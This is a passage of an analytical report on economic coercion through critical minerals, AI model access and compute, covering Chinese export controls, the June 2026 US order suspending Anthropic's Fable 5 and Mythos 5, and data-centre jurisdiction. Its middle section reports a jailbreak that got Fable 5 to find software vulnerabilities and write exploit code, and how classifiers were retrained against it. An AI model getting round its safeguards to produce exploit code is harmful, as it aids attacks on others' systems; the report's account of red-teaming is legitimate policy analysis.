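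The US-China tariff truce also expires on 10 January. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods the day after the second extension, and that Xi may meet Trump again in Miami in December. The short extensions let Beijing threaten the same controls at each round of talks.

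China kept using its controls against Japan during the truce. In January 2026 it prohibited dual-use exports that could strengthen Japan's military, after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said that Japan would help defend Taiwan. In February it placed 20 Japanese companies and organisations under an outright ban and 20 more on a watch list. China exported no gallium to Japan in the first two months of the year, down from about 8 tonnes a year earlier, but its magnet shipments to Japan rose (Jennings and Nurmamat, *China cuts exports of 2 hi-tech metals to Japan*). CSIS's *China's Rare Earth Campaign Against Japan* notes that China framed its 2024 and 2025 measures largely as trade retaliation but openly tied these to sovereignty and security.

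### What the controls achieved

China never publicly said what it wanted in return for lifting its controls on the United States. It suspended the October rules as part of a trade deal, so it was using them as a bargaining tool, even though MOFCOM had justified them by citing world peace and non-proliferation, which would make them a form of denial.

The April licence requirements are harder to classify. China imposed them a month after rebels in Myanmar had disrupted its supply of heavy rare earths, and Sanderson suggests that China may have been keeping scarce material for its own factories. That would help explain why it did not give them up in Busan. He expects China to keep the requirements whatever Washington offers.

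The United States made its concessions in 2025, after China imposed the rare-earth controls. It lowered tariffs, allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip, a decision Commerce Secretary Lutnick linked to magnets, and suspended the rule that had extended its trade blacklist to subsidiaries. Sanderson thinks the Chinese controls probably influenced the tariff cuts, and Wong and Jennings, in *China and Japan aren't talking. Will their rare earth trade go quiet?*, credit the controls with helping to bring about the truce. Trump had other reasons to settle, including the cost of the tariffs to American importers. But he suspended the blacklist rule when it was only weeks old, which is hard to explain without pressure from China.

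The gallium and germanium controls had achieved much less. Kumar and Kotasthane (2026), in *Lessons from China's Weaponisation of Critical Minerals*, find that they raised international prices of the high-purity metals by more than 200 per cent but did not reduce American industry's consumption or give China lasting leverage. Companies that use only a few kilograms of a metal can pay three times as much for it. The US Geological Survey had estimated that a complete ban would cost the American economy 3.4 billion dollars, about a hundredth of one per cent of GDP (*China germanium and gallium ban could lead to $3.4B hole*). By contrast, carmakers that ran out of magnets in 2025 had to stop production, and they had far more political influence than gallium users.

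A ban on sales to one country also lets some supply through, as the Arab oil embargo on the Netherlands did. An editor's note to Wang and colleagues' article predicted that, as long as China kept selling to other countries, American firms would buy through them, as Chinese firms had done with chips. Steady American consumption fits that prediction, though companies may also have drawn on stocks or recycled more metal.

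Licences that apply to every buyer are harder to get around. They work more like the Arab production cuts, because they can reduce supply to the whole world outside China. The price of gallium outside China reached a record in April 2026, five months after China suspended the ban on sales to the United States, while the price inside China held steady. CSIS argues that a real return of Chinese supply would have brought the outside price down.

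### How long a replacement takes

In 2025 Lynas, which Japan financed in 2011, became the first company to separate heavy rare earths commercially outside China, in Malaysia. MP Materials, which owns Mountain Pass, planned to start commissioning heavy rare-earth separation in mid-2026 and to add samarium by 2028. Magnet factories are quicker to build than separation plants. Companies have announced or begun up to 50,000 tonnes of annual magnet capacity in the United States that could be ready by 2030, compared with current imports of about 3,000 tonnes. Some of these projects will probably never open, and those that do will need dysprosium or terbium for their heat-resistant magnets.

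China can also hinder new foreign producers without restricting exports. It sets annual production quotas, and when it raised them in 2023 and 2024, prices fell and foreign projects became less viable. Chinese magnet makers can reclaim 13 per cent value-added tax when they export, but foreign rivals that buy Chinese rare earths cannot reclaim the tax they pay on them. Because of these pressures, Lynas's latest contract with its Japanese partners guarantees a minimum price of 110 dollars a kilogram for neodymium and praseodymium, the main magnet metals.

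The US government has committed almost $3 billion to rare-earth companies since 2025, and General Motors has signed contracts with magnet makers outside China. Some people cite these moves as evidence that China is squandering its position. Sanderson expects China to lose some long-term influence, especially over defence companies, but to remain able to disrupt foreign supply chains for the foreseeable future.

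The two views mostly concern different periods. China's pressure worked in 2025, and China gave up little, since it kept the April licences. Its hold on magnets could weaken around 2030, and its hold on heavy rare earths later, provided that other governments keep paying for alternatives after prices fall. Japan's experience suggests that reducing dependence on China is hard. Sanderson considers Japan the most successful country outside China at diversifying, yet China still supplied about 76 per cent of its rare-earth imports in January 2026. Although that figure covers only one month, it is not far below the 82 per cent of 2010.

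## The withdrawal of AI models and cloud services from foreign users

A ban on selling chips or metals takes months to hurt buyers because they keep what they already have, but people who use an AI model over the internet can lose access immediately. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the American developer Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models without a licence, and within hours nobody could use them, including Americans.

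### The order of June 2026

Three days earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests likely to help a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of approved organisations for defending computer systems.

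The dispute began at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Reddie (2026) recounts in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the finding to officials.

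The Commerce Department gave no public explanation. The fullest version of the government's case came from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser quoted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Sacks said that Anthropic had refused officials' request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work.

The department's letter arrived at 5.21 pm Washington time on Friday. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before Anthropic gave either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard. The definition covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, unless they were permanent residents. Anthropic had no reliable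 way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It said that new releases would halt across the industry if every developer had to recall a model over such a finding. Anthropic later tested other models on the same task, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all of them, including much weaker models and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code.

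Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the finding, since it had filed for a stock market listing a few weeks earlier. It also reports that government testers found its safeguards extraordinarily strong, but that judgement reached the public through Anthropic. The comparison with other models is better evidence because anyone with Amazon's report can repeat it.

On 26 June Lutnick partly relented, letting certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 without a licence. This restored the version with fewer safeguards first, for American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, while the public version remained unavailable.

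Lutnick lifted the requirement for both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refuses more harmless requests from programmers. In a letter described by DW, Lutnick wrote that he had acted after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, and computing power for testing them. Fable 5 returned on Anthropic's own services on 1 July, almost three weeks after the shutdown, and the company said the cloud platforms would follow as soon as possible.

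### Why every cloud platform lost the models at once

Customers could reach Fable 5 directly through Anthropic, through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, or through products built on it, such as GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot. Signing up with two of these suppliers in case one failed would not have helped on 12 June.

A cloud platform provides the servers and billing, but the model belongs to its developer. Lutnick's order covered every transfer of the models to a foreigner, by any route, so Anthropic risked penalties if a reseller kept serving them to foreigners. Amazon told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to a notice copied in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 across Copilot the same day. The resellers could hardly have refused, because they are American companies and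 the Commerce Department could have sent them letters too.

A second cloud provider protects a customer against a fire or power cut at the first, but if a government orders a developer to withdraw its model, the customer needs a model from another developer, preferably one in another country.

Anthropic's older models kept working, and a programmer using Copilot could switch to Claude Opus 4.8 by changing a setting. Companies that had built Fable 5 into their own software had more work to do. Lawyers writing in National Law Review advised them to trace every internal tool and automated process that might call the model, including any set to adopt the newest version by default. They also warned that a replacement might need fresh checks against customer contracts and data rules. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that some businesses stopped in the middle of tasks,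 usually with no remedy under their contracts.

The harm was probably small, mostly because Fable 5 was three days old and few customers can have come to depend on it. An order against a model that companies had spent a year building into their systems would be just as easy to write and would do much more damage.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out on Mondaq. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence because its product might otherwise reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. According to Just Security, the department has used these notices, known as "is-informed" letters,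 fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

The second ground fits the order poorly because it concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, while the order covered every foreigner, including a nurse in Canada or an engineer from Japan working in California. Lutnick did not explain which military uses the models made possible.

A deeper objection is that a user may not receive any technology at all. American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a deemed export requires a release of the technology, and that the department said in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. A user of Fable 5 sends a question and gets an answer, while the model's weights, the numbers that make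 it work, stay on the server. The department had also advised three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export.

The government could answer that access leaks the technology gradually. In distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The Harvard essay counters that programmers can sometimes reconstruct ordinary software's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the rules on deemed exports still exclude that version.

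Rozenshtein suggests a stronger argument for the government. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items, and some of those items are tools for cyberattacks. An answer that helps someone build such a tool might therefore itself be an export. That argument seems sound, but it would justify a ban only on certain answers, not on the whole model. To defend the order this way, the government would also have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards could not block those answers, which was the point in dispute.

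Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down (The Next Web, 2026). Because Lutnick lifted the requirement a week later, little remains for a judge to block, and the case seems unlikely to settle the matter.

Others objected to how the government had acted. The American and British governments had both examined Fable 5 before its release. CEPA, a Washington think tank, criticised officials for then having it switched off within 24 hours of a complaint from one company. Days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the state should be able to block a dangerous model, provided that independent testers had assessed it and safeguards prevented political favouritism. The department published no criteria, so other developers could not tell what would lead it to send them a similar letter.

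The department has not since written a rule to supply them. Its November 2026 rule on rented chips also removed the only listed control on the weights of AI models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The statute and regulation that Lutnick cited remain in force.

Officials may not need formal orders to restrict foreign access. On the day Lutnick eased the controls on Mythos 5, another American developer released its new models only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and told the government who they were. The developer described the restriction as a short-term step. A foreign customer left off such a list loses access as it would under a formal order, but has no order to challenge in court.

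### Denial abroad, pressure at home

The order was a form of denial towards foreigners, because Washington asked no foreign government for anything. It was crude because it treated a NATO ally's citizens the same as a hostile intelligence service.

The government's treatment of Anthropic looks much more like coercion. Sacks says that before officials sent the letter, they had told Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic changed its safeguards and gave the government more access, and Lutnick then lifted the controls. The pressure probably worked, although Anthropic had been cooperating with government testers for nearly two years and might have agreed to some of these changes anyway.

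Withdrawing Fable 5 seems to have done very little to keep the capability in Amazon's report from anyone who wanted it. If Anthropic's tests are right, half a dozen other models could provide it while Fable 5 was unavailable.

Some Europeans saw the episode as proof that America could switch off their AI, but Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, argues in *The Anthropic episode* that it was probably a security problem in need of better rules, and certainly not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. The facts mostly support him about the motive, since the shutdown also affected Americans and ended within three weeks. The most likely alternative motive was domestic. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a blacklisting, the government reportedly had no plans to control other companies' comparable models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated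 the order.

The motive matters less to a government deciding whether to rely on such a service. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, warned that Europe could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China have since spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. America's closest allies built Europe's system, even though Washington never cut them off.

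CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* makes the same point about night-vision equipment, commercial satellites and encryption, where strict American controls encouraged buyers to look elsewhere, even for inferior products. Several governments already have plans for AI systems under their own control, and the June order gave them a stronger case for funding those plans.

### Microsoft, the International Criminal Court and Nayara

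The Commerce Department had to order Anthropic to act. In other cases, companies have decided for themselves what the law required or acted without any order, and the facts are often harder to establish.

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft said it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, but it acknowledged that Khan had been disconnected and said it had been in touch with the court throughout.

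Those statements can all be true, since Microsoft may have kept serving the court while one sanctioned official lost his account. It is unclear whether Microsoft or the court decided to cut him off. Either way, American sanctions on one person cut off his service in the Netherlands, though neither he nor his employer was American. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

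In a second case, the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy on 18 July 2025. Nayara runs one of India's largest oil refineries, and the Russian state oil company Rosneft owns 49 per cent of the company. Within days Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other services, although India does not recognise EU sanctions. Nayara complained that it had paid for its licences in full and could not reach its own data. It went to the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services by the end of the month.

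The EU had not publicly asked Microsoft to do this, and Microsoft never explained its decision in detail. The company does a lot of business in Europe, so its lawyers probably preferred the risk of angering one Indian customer to the risk of breaking European law. Companies that operate in many countries tend to follow the strictest law that might apply to them, so a government's sanctions can affect users outside its jurisdiction.

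The refinery kept running because its main equipment is pumps and furnaces, and losing email was only a nuisance. A software company would have been much worse off.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Ukraine's army has relied on Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, since the first weeks of the Russian invasion. Ukraine has the terminals, but SpaceX decides where they connect.

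In September 2022, Ukrainian naval drones heading for the Russian fleet in occupied Crimea lost their Starlink connection. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off coverage near the coast. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on, and that he had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to activate it because he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson then corrected his account. In July 2025, Reuters reported that in a separate incident in September 2022, Musk had ordered a shutdown over parts of southern Ukraine during a Ukrainian advance. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

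By Musk's own account, a private citizen decided, without orders from any government, whether an allied army could carry out an attack. He made no demand, so this was a case of denial.

The clearest case of coercion is a disputed threat to cut off Starlink in Ukraine. Reuters reported in February 2025 that American negotiators had raised the possibility while pressing Ukraine to sign a minerals deal. Musk called the report false, and the service continued. If the report was right, Washington tied a private company's service to a demand on a foreign government, which it did not do with Fable 5.

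Ukraine could not have replaced Starlink quickly, because no other network had nearly as many satellites, or as many cheap terminals at the front. It was therefore far less able to refuse a supplier's demands than a programmer who loses access to one AI model and can select another from a menu.

### Three layers of control over a data centre abroad

Governments worried about such cut-offs often require data centres to be located in their own territory. The host state then has authority over the building, but other governments may have authority over the company that runs it and the chips inside.

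International law recognises the first kind of authority under the territorial principle. Under the nationality principle, a state can also give orders to its own companies when they act abroad. The United States and China both have laws requiring their companies to hand over data wherever it is stored. The third layer depends on where the chips come from, because American export controls apply to most advanced AI chips wherever they go.

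Suppose an American company runs a data centre in Frankfurt with Nvidia chips. Germany controls the site, but the US government can order the company to close a customer's account, which staff in the United States could do in minutes. Germany could forbid the company to obey, which would force it to break one country's law or the other's. If a German company ran the same site, the US government could restrict its chips but could not give it that order directly.

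Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, tried to measure how much computing outside the United States falls under the second layer. They searched for projects in 193 countries by asking an AI search tool the same question about each, and ran ordinary searches where it found nothing clear. They then checked each entry by hand. The search ended in the third quarter of 2024 and found 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries, worth about 360 billion dollars. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or provided cloud services there, but not if it only supplied money or hardware.

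Few data centres publish how many chips they have, so the team used investment as a rough measure of computing capacity:

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18 per cent | 48 per cent | 56 per cent |
| Chinese | 8 per cent | 5 per cent | about 0 |
| From the host country | 10 per cent | 11 per cent | 19 per cent |
| From another country | 12 per cent | about 0 | about 0 |
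| Unknown | 53 per cent | 36 per cent | 25 per cent |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects, but these account for about half of the investment because they are larger. Every AI project that disclosed its processors used American designs, so reliance on American processor designs was even more widespread than reliance on American operators.

The table's largest weakness is its last row, the projects with unknown operators. The American share of investment is 48 per cent if none of those operators is American and 84 per cent if all of them are. Among projects with a known operator, it is 75 per cent. Many of the unknown cases may be planned sites that had not yet chosen an operator, and some of those will never open.

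Richardson and colleagues then estimated how much of the world's computing the United States could claim authority over. They took an industry estimate that 54 per cent of capacity is on American soil and added 48 per cent of the rest:

0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 ≈ 0.76

The 76 per cent figure is less reliable than it looks. The 54 per cent comes from a count of hyperscale data centres, the very large sites run by the biggest cloud companies, while the 775 projects include government supercomputers and small local sites. The team also acknowledges that Chinese projects are badly underreported, which inflates the American share.

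Another calculation avoids part of the second problem. The Carnegie estimates for 2025 leave about 11 per cent of advanced AI clusters outside the United States and China. If American companies run 56 per cent of those, as in the AI column of the table, adding them to the three-quarters on American soil gives 0.75 + 0.11 × 0.56, or about 81 per cent. That is close to the 80 per cent Richardson and colleagues give for AI data centres. American operators abroad add only about six percentage points to the world total, but they may run most of the AI computing in the countries that host their sites.

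These numbers measure possible legal claims. Washington could enforce a claim only to the extent that the operator's cooperation and the host country's reaction allowed, and Richardson and colleagues expect that the two governments would usually have to negotiate.

A country that controlled all three layers could still have lost access to Fable 5 in June. A European company running European chips in its own building would have needed Anthropic's permission to offer the model, and Anthropic could not have given that permission without a licence from Lutnick.

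## Where energy and compute differ

Governments and companies can withhold computing power much as they withhold oil or gas, but buyers feel the loss at different speeds and have different ways to make up for it. The table compares three forms of energy with chips that a country owns and computing power that it rents.

| Supply | Storage | Rerouting | Time until users feel a cut-off | Time to replace | Who can cut it off |
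|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | Months, in tanks | Easy by tanker, unless a strait closes | Weeks, though prices move sooner | Weeks from other sellers' stocks, months from new shale wells | Exporting governments, or forces that can attack the route |
| Gas | Days to months, depending on the country | Hard by pipeline, easier as LNG | Days in winter, much longer in summer | Weeks or months for extra cargoes, years for new LNG plants | Exporters, transit states, or forces that can attack the route |
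| Electricity | Minutes in batteries, days as generator fuel | Only over lines with spare capacity | At once without backup | Hours if the equipment is intact, years after the loss of a large transformer | Utilities, grid operators, regulators, attackers |
| Owned chips | They keep working for years | New chips can come through other countries, often illegally | Over several years | More than a decade, judging by China | Chip designers, factories and the governments that license sales |
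| Rented compute | None | To other sites, if they have room and will sell | Minutes | Days if others have room, about two years or more for a new site | Cloud operators, their governments, host states, attackers |

Oil is quick to replace partly because a company can drill a shale well and start pumping within weeks or a few months, as Akimitsu (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence*. The metals used to make AI chips take much longer to replace because a new mine usually needs a decade or more to go from discovery to first output.

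### Fuel burns up, chips grow old

A country that loses its fuel supplier can work out when its fuel will run out. IAPS compares compute with oil and points to the American oil embargo on Japan in 1941, which gave Japan's leaders a reason to strike before their shrinking reserves were gone. A chip ban sets no such deadline because the chips a country already owns keep working, so its government can always put off a decision. This probably makes a chip ban less likely than a fuel embargo to provoke a war, and also less likely to force a concession.

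Chips lose value, however. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume in their financial model that owners replace them every four years, whereas oil stored for four years is still usable.

A customer who rents compute has no stock at all, so in the buffer formula S is zero.

### One country rents, another owns

Suppose country A uses 100 MW of AI computing, of which it owns 60 MW at home and rents 40 MW abroad. If the foreign supplier closes the account, A drops to 60 MW within a day.

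The damage depends on what A was using the machines for. If 70 of its 100 MW answered users' requests and 30 trained new models, A would still be 10 MW short after stopping all training, so about one request in seven would go unanswered. The shortfall would be larger if the home site did not already hold the models and data that the foreign site was using. A also stops paying rent, which at the Carnegie figures comes to nearly 80 million dollars a month, so its net loss is what the computing was worth to its users beyond that rent.

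A then has to rent 40 MW from someone else or build it. If one company decided to cut A off, another may replace it within days. If the US government ordered the cut-off, A may have to build, because such an order can reach the operators of most large AI data centres outside China. A new site takes 22 to 42 months in the countries that Phillips-Robins and colleagues studied.

Country B owns all of its 100 MW of compute but can buy no more chips. It loses no compute on the day the ban starts. Suppose for simplicity that B starts level with the leading countries or companies, although 100 MW is no longer enough for that, and that the leaders triple their compute each year. B then has a third of their compute after one year, a ninth after two and a twenty-seventh after three.

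Tripling is a reasonable guess, because Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of training a leading model has grown 2.4 times a year since 2016 and 3.5 times a year since 2020. They add that growth may be slowing as power, money and data run short. Slower growth would leave B less far behind.

B's models would still improve during the ban, because better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, according to the research that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. After two years, B's unchanged machines could do what would have taken eight times as many when the ban began. The leaders would have reached that point after about one year, when they had three times the compute and better methods had made it 2.8 times as effective, for a combined gain of about 8.5 times. So after two years B would be about a year behind, and it would fall back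 by roughly another six months for each further year of the ban.

At least for the first two years, that fits Woodward and Rogoyski's remark that a determined state can always build last year's model. It also assumes that B learns new methods as quickly as the leaders do, which may not happen if the leaders stop publishing them. B also has far fewer machines to run its models on, so it can serve fewer users.

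B is better off in the first week, but A may be ahead by the second year. If A can still buy chips and triples its remaining 60 MW within a year, it passes B's 100 MW in less than six months. That growth requires buildings and grid connections that are already close to completion. Without them, A could stay at 60 MW, and worse off than B, for two years or longer.

### Cutting off one customer

In 1973 the Arab oil producers couldn't single out the Netherlands, because oil companies sent other countries' oil there. A cloud operator can cut off a single account, a much narrower target than an oil embargo can reach. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey et al., 2026) cites Microsoft's decision in 2025 to end one Israeli military unit's access to its cloud services.

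This precision also makes a cut-off cheap for the supplier. Gazprom lost the income from gas it could not sell elsewhere. An operator that cuts off country A's 40 MW loses nearly 80 million dollars a month, but only until another customer takes the machines, which may not be long while chips are scarce. The cut-off does the operator more harm by alarming its other foreign customers.

The supplier can also restore the service as easily as it cut it off. This makes coercion more effective, because a target has little reason to give in unless it believes the supply will return. Woodward and Rogoyski expect governments to restore access selectively in return for security commitments, purchases from favoured companies or limits on cooperation with China.

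Small customers can slip through because, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, suppliers struggle to enforce nationality rules on individual accounts. They note that the Chinese state-sponsored hackers Anthropic caught in 2025 had been using its commercial coding tool. A ministry or bank that signs contracts in its own name can't hide this way, so precise targeting works best against customers who buy openly.

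Owned chips are safe from this kind of cut-off unless they have remote switches or location locks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that these features would give control to a few chip-producing states.

### Moving the work instead of the fuel

According to Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend*, data moves more easily than electricity, so a country short of power can have its computing done abroad. France and the United Arab Emirates signed a framework for this in February 2025. It provides for a one-gigawatt AI data centre in France for the UAE and for "data embassies", which are stores of data on foreign soil that remain under the home country's control.

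*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) is more cautious, because power, cooling, signal delay and reliability limit where operators can run a job. Signal delay matters little for most uses of AI today, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect it to matter more for industrial robots, self-driving cars and live translation. Laws that require data to stay in the country can rule out moving a job abroad.

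A job that can run anywhere still needs free machines. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that chips are busy 70 per cent of the time on average. If that held everywhere and the world lost 5 per cent of its compute, the remaining sites could absorb the work by running about 74 per cent of the time. But much of the idle time falls at night, or on machines that owners hold back for their own busy hours. IAPS argues that demand for the best chips far exceeds supply, which suggests that an outsider would find little to rent. Oil importers were in the same position in 1973, when Texas had no idle wells left to open.

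### Why delay hurts more than expensive power

Akimitsu gives a simple rule for how much a dearer input raises the cost of a product. The input's share of the cost is

θ = p·x / C

where p is the input's price, x is the amount that goes into each unit of the product, and C is what that unit costs to make. If the price rises by 10 per cent, the cost rises by θ times 10 per cent. Suppose gallium makes up a hundredth of one per cent of the cost of a chip. A tenfold rise in its price then adds less than a tenth of one per cent to the cost. But if the factory can't get any gallium, it can't make the chip.

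This seems to conflict with the German gas forecast, which predicted little damage because gas was a small share of spending. But German users could partly do without gas, while a data centre cannot run without electricity.

Raising the price of electricity therefore puts little pressure on an AI data centre. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that chips and servers cost owners about seven times as much per year as electricity does. In their model, doubling the price of electricity for the whole life of a 100 MW American site lowers the site's value by 441 million dollars, or about 4.4 per cent of roughly 10 billion. A price spike of a few months, like those that follow the closure of a strait, would cost far less.

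A one-year delay in opening costs about 550 million dollars, as much as a permanent gas price rise of about 125 per cent. A three-month delay costs about 178 million, as much as a permanent rise of 40 per cent. A utility that holds up a connection for a year can therefore do more damage than a gas exporter that doubles its price, even unintentionally. According to Akimitsu, a new American power station now typically waits about five years for permission to connect to the grid, up from less than two in 2008.

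Shutting down a running site is even worse than delaying its opening. Owners usually buy the chips last, so a three-month delay before opening postpones spending on chips as well as income. A three-month shutdown after opening loses nearly $600 million in revenue while the chips continue to age.

These results depend on strong demand for AI. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that their revenue figures are much less certain than their cost figures. If chip rental prices fell sharply, a year's delay would cost less and the price of power would matter more. Their model also counts money year by year, so its estimates for short delays change in jumps.

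### Could a host state act like OPEC?

Phillips-Robins and colleagues claim that even a single-digit share of the world's compute could give a host leverage like OPEC's, but only if the threat to take it offline is credible.

If a host shut down one gigawatt of new sites, the lost revenue would be nearly 2 billion dollars a month. In the model, a chip rents for 10 dollars an hour and is busy 70 per cent of the time, so it earns about 5,100 dollars a month. A new 100 MW site, a tenth of a gigawatt, earns nearly 200 million dollars a month, which implies that it holds a little under 40,000 chips.

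Who bears that loss depends on who owns the chips. If an American cloud company owns them, it loses the revenue and its customers lose the use of the machines. The host loses some tax and the sale of electricity, which in the model's American case is less than 5 per cent of revenue, or under 100 million dollars a month. A host in that position could inflict a loss some twenty times its own, which is the lopsided dependence that Hirschman described.

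If a company backed by the host's own government owns the chips, the host loses the whole 2 billion dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski put the capital cost of a one-gigawatt AI site at almost 40 billion dollars, and computing equipment accounts for about 80 per cent of such costs. If that cost is spread over four years, the equipment loses about 670 million dollars of value a month whether or not it runs. Washington has licensed chip exports to two state-backed companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia, so the Gulf states would bear most of the loss if those chips sat idle.

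An oil exporter that withholds supply has two advantages over a compute host. It can sell the oil later, whereas an unused hour of computing is lost. A large exporter can also earn more by selling less. Suppose OPEC supplies 40 per cent of the world's oil, the top of the range Akimitsu gives, and cuts its output by a tenth, so that world supply falls by 4 per cent. If a 10 per cent rise in price cuts use by 1 per cent, the price rises by about 40 per cent, and OPEC earns 0.9 × 1.4 = 1.26 times what it did before.

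If a bloc with 5 per cent of the world's compute withheld a tenth of its machines, world supply would fall by half of one per cent. If buyers of compute were as reluctant to cut back as buyers of oil, the price would rise by about 5 per cent, and the bloc's revenue would fall to 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945 times its previous level. Other hosts would gain from the higher price, including the United States, which has about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing and would be the most likely target. Demand for compute is probably more flexible than demand for oil, because companies can postpone training and experiments, so the price would rise by less than 5 per cent.

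Cutting off even a small share of supply can do harm. The Arab producers removed only about 7.5 per cent of world oil output in 1973, but they were prepared to forgo sales for a political aim, at a time when nobody else had spare capacity. A compute host would need the same conditions. In response, the United States could refuse licences for replacement chips, investors would go elsewhere, and customers who had moved their work out might not come back.

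The threat to switch off a site is therefore most believable from a government that expects to lose those things anyway, for example in a war. Delay is a more usable form of pressure. By the Carnegie figures, delaying a new one-gigawatt campus by a year would cut its value by about $5.5 billion. Officials could blame a shortage of transformers, much as Gazprom blamed a turbine.

No Gulf state yet has a large enough share of AI computing to test the idea. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite a forecast that AI data centres will draw more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. If the planned campus in Abu Dhabi reached its full 5 gigawatts by then, it would account for a little under 5 per cent of that total.

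### One capture point or several

CSIS argues that compute has no single place where one power could capture the supply. Compute depends on several chokepoints, such as chips, software, energy and data centres, so an embargo of the whole market is unlikely, and opportunities for pressure are more limited and conditional. Just Security takes nearly the opposite view. It describes commodity trade as diffuse, with relatively few chokepoints, whereas a handful of companies, and sometimes one person, can withdraw AI at will.

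Akimitsu's measurements help settle this. He uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which antitrust authorities calculate by squaring each seller's percentage share of a market and adding the squares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American agencies call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. The table gives his results for July 2026.

| Layer | Largest share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | 19 per cent, one company | about 1,150 |
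| Cloud infrastructure | 63 per cent, three companies | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | about 57 per cent, one company | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90 per cent, TSMC | 8,100 |
| Gallium production | 99 per cent, China | 9,804 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100 per cent, ASML | about 10,000 |

A bloc with 40 per cent of the world's oil adds only 1,600 points to the concentration index for oil, even if its members act as one. So Just Security is right about chipmaking and its materials, which are far more concentrated than oil. Its argument is less convincing for the models and clouds that customers deal with directly, where the index is low. Its contrast between energy and compute also fits poorly with the closure of Hormuz, which the same article cites as a warning against building AI on imported fuel.

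Counting by company can understate concentration, however. When Akimitsu groups model developers by country, the index rises to about 5,500, because nearly all of them are American or Chinese. Customers have a dozen alternatives if they fear one company's decision, but they have to look mainly to China if they fear a decision by the US government. In July 2026, Chinese models that anyone can download drew about 66 per cent of the activity on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models. That is only one platform, but it suggests that many customers already find Chinese models acceptable.

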